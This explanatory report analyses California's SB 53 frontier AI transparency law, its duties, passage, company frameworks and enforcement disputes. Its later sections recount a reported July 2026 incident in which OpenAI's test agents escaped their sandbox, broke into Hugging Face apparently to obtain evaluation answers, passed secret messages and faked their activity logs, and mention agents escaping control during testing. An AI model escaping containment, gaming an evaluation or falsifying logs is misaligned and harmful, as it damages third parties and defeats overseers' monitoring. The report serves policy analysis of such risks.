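# California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act: its duties, its passage and the positions taken on it

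## How did SB 53 replace the vetoed SB 1047, and whom does it cover?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the largest general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that train such models must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents to the state. The richest of these companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law protects certain employees who raise concerns and calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. It does not license models, set a safety standard or forbid any release. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and that veto shaped much of the new law.

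### SB 1047 and the veto

Unlike SB 53, which mostly regulates what developers disclose, SB 1047 would have regulated what they do. It covered models trained with 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for SB 53's last committee hearing, describes the main duties in SB 1047. Before training began, a developer would have needed full safety protocols, including cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut down the whole system if the model proved dangerous. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harms, keep the results and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and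 a new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the scope of the law by regulation. Operators of computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. A company that had spent $200 million on that computing would have risked a penalty of up to $20 million, or $60 million for a repeat offence. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

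Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, took part in critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so strict standards would apply to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not dispute the bill's aim, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

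### The working group

To meet the demand for evidence, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group released a draft report in March 2025 and took public comments until 8 April. CalMatters (2025) reported that the draft warned of "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms" from powerful AI without proper safeguards. The final report followed on 17 June.

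The group advised policymakers to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. It mainly recommended disclosure, because developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and it cited the tobacco industry to show what can happen when companies keep their research on risk to themselves. It also proposed incident reporting, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no existing law. On scope, it wanted lawmakers to be able to change the numbers in a threshold as technology changes, and to replace the metric if it stops working.

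In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the group's approach as "trust but verify" and wrote that the bill implements this through disclosure. This slightly overstates how much verification the bill provides. The group had also stressed independent evaluation, and a July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the audit requirement in September. The main remaining checks on what a developer reports about itself are incident reports, whistleblowers, the Attorney General's power to sue, and any outside testing the developer chooses to arrange.

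### Passage through the legislature

LegiScan's *CA SB53* dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025, five months before the working group finished. The early bill kept two parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and was titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. The law firm Covington & Burling described this version as "a foundation model whistleblower bill". The transparency duties were not yet in the text, so the unanimous vote is not evidence of support for them.

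Wiener added those duties on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, describes the expanded bill. Any developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on each model it released, and report critical incidents to the Attorney General. The committee then added the 2030 audits and limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Amendments of 5 September revised the bill again, limiting the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and making several concessions to the bill's opponents.

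The Assembly passed this version on 12 September by 59 votes to 7, with 14 members absent. Because the Assembly had changed the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it concurred on 13 September by 29 to 8. This was the full Senate's first vote on the transparency duties, so it is a better measure of senators' opinion than their earlier vote on the bill.

### Which models and which companies

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic calculations on a chip). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A frontier developer is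 anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is 60% of the threshold for a frontier model. If the company then uses 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, although neither stage would have crossed the threshold alone. If the company planned both stages from the start, it was arguably a frontier developer from the first day of pre-training, because the definition covers computing a developer intends to use as well as computing it has already used.

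What the company must then do depends on its revenue. At $400 million, it has to publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it may not silence or punish the employees responsible for managing such incidents when they report dangers. At $600 million, it must do all this and also:

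- write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk;
- add summaries of its risk assessments to the transparency report;
- send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models;
- run an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns.

Revenue also determines which developers can be fined. The transparency chapter's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the $400 million company would not face them for breaching its publishing and reporting duties.

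The revenue test counts income from every business in the corporate family. A laboratory that earns almost nothing is therefore "large" if a supermarket chain with $2 billion in sales controls it, while an independent laboratory with the same model and equally low revenue is not. The working group had cautioned against this kind of test, writing that "Generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable", a passage that the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted to the legislature. It reasoned that small firms can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done, and that a revenue test may cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The committee's staff defended the two tiers as a way to put the heavier duties on better-resourced companies while keeping a baseline for everyone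 above the computing threshold. That reasonably addresses the concern about small companies that train at frontier scale, but not about companies that reach dangerous capabilities with less than 10^26 operations, which have no duties under the transparency chapter.

Newsom thus signed a law that is open to the first objection in his own veto message. SB 53 leaves out smaller models. It also leaves out specialised ones, since a model built for one narrow scientific task is not a foundation model, however dangerous it may be. The legislature partly conceded this in its findings, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. The main difference from SB 1047 is that SB 53 places a lighter burden on a company covered needlessly. Such a company would have had to pay for audits and build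 a shutdown capability under SB 1047, whereas SB 53 mostly requires documentation.

The law's coverage is unclear if the company with the 6 × 10^25 model releases it openly and an unrelated company applies the 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The model appears to cross the threshold, because its count includes the original run. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that "the person has used", and the second company itself used only half of the required amount. The trade associations had asked for a clause clarifying that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the legislature did not add one.

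### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Being covered matters mostly because of what a developer must then assess and disclose, and that depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

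- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The committee's staff linked this list to the working group's idea of marginal risk. They wrote that a search engine can point someone to the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model can put the information together and guide a user through making a pathogen.

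The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A loss in the value of a company's shares is not property damage, so a fall in share prices, however large, does not by itself meet the $1 billion threshold.

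Changes between July and September 2025 widened the definition in one respect and narrowed it in others. The casualty threshold fell from more than 100 people to more than 50, which widened it. The July text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text covers only harm from a single incident. If an AI system defrauded 300,000 people of $5,000 each, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 300,000 separate incidents. The July text also covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final text counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack on a power grid in which a human hacker directs the model step by step probably wouldn't count under that provision, whatever the damage.

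### Yearly advice on the definitions

To keep its scope current, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether and how to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The department must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also consider how easily a company can tell before it starts training whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The committee's staff expected that more efficient training might reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model, and read the provision as broad enough to allow definitions based on capabilities.

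These recommendations are only advisory. SB 1047 would have let its new board change the scope by regulation, and the July version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. Now the legislature must pass another bill to change a threshold, which is slow for a field where the relevant numbers shift every few months. The California Department of Technology's web page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* set 1 June 2026 as the deadline for public input. As of August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency filings, listed the first recommendations as due but not yet filed.

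### CalCompute

Of the provisions in SB 1047, CalCompute survived the veto with the fewest changes. It is meant to address a hardware gap between large technology companies and universities. Researchers who want to train or study large models need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Meta, Microsoft and xAI have amassed hundreds of thousands or even millions of them, according to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025). In March 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center counted 1,044 GPUs in a shared network across more than 20 California campuses (SDSC, 2026). The comparison is rough because universities have other machines as well, but a difference of more than a hundredfold is large enough to allow for considerable error.

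The committee's staff worried about safety research, because the academic institutions that normally study whether a new technology is safe cannot work at the scale of the companies that build it. After the veto, Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, focused on market power, arguing in *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025) that the state should not let three companies "hog the infrastructure".

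SB 53 provides only for designing the cluster. It assigns this to a consortium of 14 unpaid members within the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration. The agency's secretary appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three labour representatives, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. The design must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it, which seems to rule out simply renting capacity from a commercial provider.

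The agency must submit a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The report must survey California's existing computing infrastructure, estimate what CalCompute would cost to build and maintain, and suggest funding sources. It must also recommend how to govern the cluster and choose its users, and cover the workforce and any private partnerships. The consortium dissolves once the agency submits the report.

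Under the last clause of the section, CalCompute's provisions become operative only when the legislature appropriates money for them, so without an appropriation there is no consortium and, strictly speaking, no deadline. No such appropriation has come to light. The California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues*, the relevant chapter of the enacted 2026–27 budget summary, includes $1 million to expand Poppy, the state's AI assistant for government employees, and nothing for CalCompute, though a summary can omit small items. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group collecting nominations for the 14 seats, reported that nobody had been appointed and that appointments had to wait for funding. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the entry in the state's register, showed no report as of August.

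Without waiting for the state, advocates at a non-profit also named CalCompute are writing their own version of the framework report and plan to deliver it by the statutory date. The non-profit is not a government body, and its report would not be the consortium's. The universities are also looking at alternatives. According to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026), the community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California, the intended home of CalCompute, was considering something similar in late November 2026 but had made no formal proposal.

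## What must developers publish, and what may they keep back?

SB 53 sets no safety standard for models, so much of its effect depends on what large developers write in their frontier AI frameworks. A developer violates the law if it fails to keep the commitments in its own framework.

### The frontier AI framework

The statute, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. They fall into four groups:

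- how the company measures danger, including the capability thresholds it uses and the part outside assessors play;
- how it acts on the results, including its safeguards, its review before a release or extensive internal use, and its management of risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight;
- how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft or tampering, and how it responds to critical safety incidents;
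- how it runs the framework itself, including its internal governance, its use of national, international and industry standards, and its criteria for updates.

The company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

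Suppose one company commits in its framework to outside testing before every release, while a competitor commits to it only "where appropriate". If both release a model without outside testing, the first has broken the law and the competitor probably hasn't, so a lawyer would advise either company to use the looser wording.

Critics of the law focus on this incentive to promise little. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, expects companies that write their own rules to "converge on the weakest rules". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), credits the law with holding developers to their own commitments but calls mere transparency insufficient. Gallagher also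 cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers the lack of prescribed standards arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Ball's argument is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of a statute, but developers would still have an incentive to promise little.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, though it need not change anything. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promised test on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the weaker text on 31 March. The statute does not specify which version binds the company on 5 March. No agency has to approve the justification.

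### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The basic report includes the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Apart from those restrictions, the report contains almost nothing about safety.

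A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. It can keep the full test results private. A developer can put all this in a system card or model card, the technical document that AI companies already tend to publish with a new model, so the duty mostly makes an existing practice mandatory.

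A "substantially modified" version of an existing model also needs a report, and a large developer's framework must explain how the company decides what is substantial. Google's update of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, shows why that definition matters. The update, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from the timing and the jump in scores, which are suggestive but not proof, that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, and if the model was above the computing threshold,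 users had it for seven days before Google published the documentation that SB 53 requires at release.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A limited release to selected customers therefore counts as deployment, but in-house use does not, nor does giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it.

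Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it to write code and run experiments, gives outside testers access in August and starts selling access in September. Its transparency report is due in September. If the company never sells access, it does not have to publish one, however capable the model is.

A large developer instead sends summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that receives reports under the law. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and gives to OES in writing. OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and OES's yearly report to the legislature only has to cover incidents. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their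 assessments of internal models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the move to confidential summaries among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publishing such documents could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a powerful model exists. The published framework must still cover internal use, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked to growing concern about AI systems evading their controls. The public can therefore read how a company manages unreleased models in general, but SB 53 does not entitle the public to know whether the company has a model stronger than those it has released, what that model can do, or what the company's risk assessments found.

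This is a large gap, because a company's strongest model is often unreleased. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the models OpenAI is developing as "drastically more advanced than the models currently on the market". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure came out through an investigation rather than through SB 53's publication duties.

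### Redactions and omissions

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years.

If a company explained a redaction by saying that it had removed details of an unrepaired weakness in how it stores its model weights, an attacker would know where to look. The statute allows for this by requiring the explanation only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The company decides what to remove and how much to reveal about the removal, and nobody has to approve either decision in advance.

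The Attorney General can sue over a document that does not comply, and the five-year rule means that the full text should still exist, but the office may have trouble obtaining it. The California Attorney General's Office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". Those were not SB 53 documents, but the same office would have to test a company's SB 53 redactions.

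Leaving information out of a framework may matter more than redacting it, because a company has to justify only the redactions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its SB 53 document, has no marked redactions in its chapters on risk assessment, risk tiers and incident response. But it doesn't give the performance levels that OpenAI has set in advance as signs of dangerous capability, and it refers to an incident response plan without reproducing it. For European Union purposes, the same document is the public summary of a separate Safety & Security Framework, so Californians seem to be getting a summary as their framework.

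### False statements and penalties

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The ban covers statements outside the required documents, so it can apply to an interview or a social media post. It excludes statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a company might wrongly announce that a model cannot evade its monitoring. The exception should protect the company if careful tests supported the claim, but sincere belief would not be enough if it had run no tests.

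This exception covers only statements. A company that fails to follow its own framework because of an honest misreading has no such defence, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

Large developers risk a civil penalty for missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own frameworks. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a release that omits four required risk summaries might count as one violation or four. Gallagher argues that the cap does little to deter a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. The risk that a court case would expose internal documents probably deters developers more than the fine does.

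### What companies have published

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, releasing its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework sorts models into tiers by capability and covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

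Anthropic kept this document separate from its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. Gallagher objects that the legally binding document is much thinner, because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, explained that the old version had put the company under enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. A legally enforceable promise would presumably create even more pressure, which may be why Anthropic put so few firm promises in the document that SB 53 makes binding.

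OpenAI published its framework in May 2026, more than four months after the law took effect. OpenAI too keeps an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document defines three risk tiers in each of three categories: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and loss of control. It also has a category for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. The section on safety mitigations doesn't tie particular safeguards to any tier. OpenAI withholds a model if it judges that the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels".

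OpenAI's document is also narrow in its coverage of unreleased models. It covers released models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. The statute requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use generally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first posted in December 2025, just before the law took effect, graded companies' safety frameworks. The median score was between 16% and 21% on each of four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Combining the highest score any company achieved on each criterion gave a total of 54%. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best scores reached 75%, so most companies could improve considerably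 by copying what a competitor already does. The study also found that some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification. SB 53 now requires a company to publish its justification for such a change, but only if the commitment is in the framework it uses to comply with the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice with Scott Singer as lead writer, identifies the level of detail in these documents as one of several open choices. The report treats the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, calling it a critical first step but not the final chapter. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in how detailed the documents must be: Cuéllar, a co-leader of the governor's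 working group, to Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser on the report, to OpenAI. SB 53 gives no agency the power to write rules on the contents of a framework, so a requirement for more detail would have to come from the Attorney General's lawsuits or a new statute.

### The accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026, over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

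OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

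This dispute is hard to settle from outside because it depends on what a sentence in OpenAI's policy means. A court could rule on the wording, but whether the model had long-range autonomy is a technical question, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and said the newer framework explains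 how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

The September accusation looks stronger than the February one, at least on loss of control. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of each catastrophic-risk assessment it makes under the framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary with the release, and if it made no such assessment, it may have violated its framework. Its best defence is probably that it committed to using risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

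Attorney General Rob Bonta has pursued OpenAI over a different matter, a July 2026 incident in which experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. At the end of September, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI and said the office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

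Two of the allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how tightly it controlled its tests, and of failing to comply with its own internal policies. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53, but SB 53 could still play a role in the case because the unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes. A claim that OpenAI broke its framework would face an obvious difficulty, because the agents ran on experimental models, which the framework covers only "in some cases". No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

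## What must the state be told, and who is protected for speaking up?

A developer's published documents show how it plans to manage danger. Two other parts of SB 53 help California learn when something has gone wrong. Developers must report critical safety incidents to OES, and they may not silence or punish certain employees who report dangers or violations.

### The four kinds of incident

The statute, as GovBuddy reproduces it, counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

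- someone gets into a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

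Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's strongest model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to tell OES, even though the thieves could then run the model without its safeguards. A company that lost control of a model for a week would also not have to report it under the third definition if nobody was injured as a result.

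This limit was added late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several changes that addressed opponents' concerns, including the narrowing of certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". In the same staff analysis, the committee says incident reporting is meant to catch potential harms before they become catastrophes, but a duty that mostly begins after an injury does little to achieve that.

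### How a report works

Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report as it learns more.

The statute does not define "discovering". A company might know on the first day that a model had got past its monitoring but need another month to establish that the model had deceived anyone. It could argue that the 15-day reporting period began only when it understood that this was a critical safety incident.

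If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The committee's staff gave the example of a company detecting that its model has helped to develop a bioweapon. The company would alert law enforcement first, because OES may not be able to respond as fast, and would still have to report to OES within 15 days. But the 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet one of the four definitions. Read literally, the rule may not cover the staff's example, because a bioweapon that nobody has yet released has caused no harm.

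Members of the public can also report incidents, although OES may choose not to review their reports. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. From 1 January 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. CalMatters pointed out that the public will therefore not learn which models were involved. Few companies train models at this scale, so OES may have to omit much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

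### Following a federal rule instead

OES may adopt a regulation that lets developers follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting duty. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its incident-reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. It does not have to require any report to California.

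A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard declares this to OES and then satisfies California's reporting section by meeting that standard. If it falls short, it violates SB 53. California could therefore enforce federal guidance that is voluntary under federal law. OES must revoke a federal rule's designation if the rule stops qualifying.

The arrangement spares companies from reporting the same event twice, and the committee's staff thought it might help create a national reporting standard. However, California might stop receiving some reports directly. The arrangement covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to provide its framework, transparency reports and summaries on internal use. The clause has little application for now, as the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, according to the San Francisco news site Mission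 Local.

### What OES has set up and received

Cal OES takes reports through an online portal run by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. On the portal's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES invites developers and members of the public to submit incident reports confidentially. Large developers can also use the portal to submit their summaries of risk from internal use.

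It is not publicly known whether anyone has filed an incident report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow of OES whether the portal had received any, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents and that OpenAI's had not met the threshold, but he did not say whether the portal had received any reports.

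Snow also said that the centre had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties after the summer's incidents, and that it was still establishing its operating procedures for such events. The law had been in force for seven months by then. According to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, how to sort and prioritise incoming information was one of the design choices still open in November. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined OES.

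### The incidents of July 2026

The first major test of the definitions began when OpenAI ran an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated test environment. The models escaped to the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

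Three of the definitions are easy to rule out. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which excludes the definitions based on access to weights and on loss of control, no matter how completely OpenAI had lost control. The damage was far below the catastrophic scale, which excludes a third. Arnold and Llerena reach the same conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), then examine the fourth definition element by element.

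They first ask whether the models deceived OpenAI. In July, they thought this possible but uncertain, because the models might have just used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public showed whether the models had tried to hide what they did. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had given access, reported on the incident. According to Mission Local's account of their findings, about 700 agents had joined the attack, and the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsified logs are much better evidence of deception than an escape alone, at least if the agents falsified them to defeat OpenAI's monitoring.

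The next element concerns the setting. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that overstates the exclusion.

They find the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They argue that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it might do, and that an incident with no physical injury and limited financial loss falls far short of mass casualties. That is a fair objection, but this element requires increased risk, not harm. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and this incident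 involved both. It remains unclear whether the attack showed that damage on the required scale had become materially more likely.

At the hearing, Snow gave the state's position that the incident "did not meet the threshold", and a spokesperson for OES later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Snow and Bauer-Kahan discussed the thresholds for casualties and property damage but not the fourth definition, which is based on deception. Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. Whether the incident meets the fourth definition is less clear than his answer suggests, and his view may not be final, since the Attorney General enforces the law.

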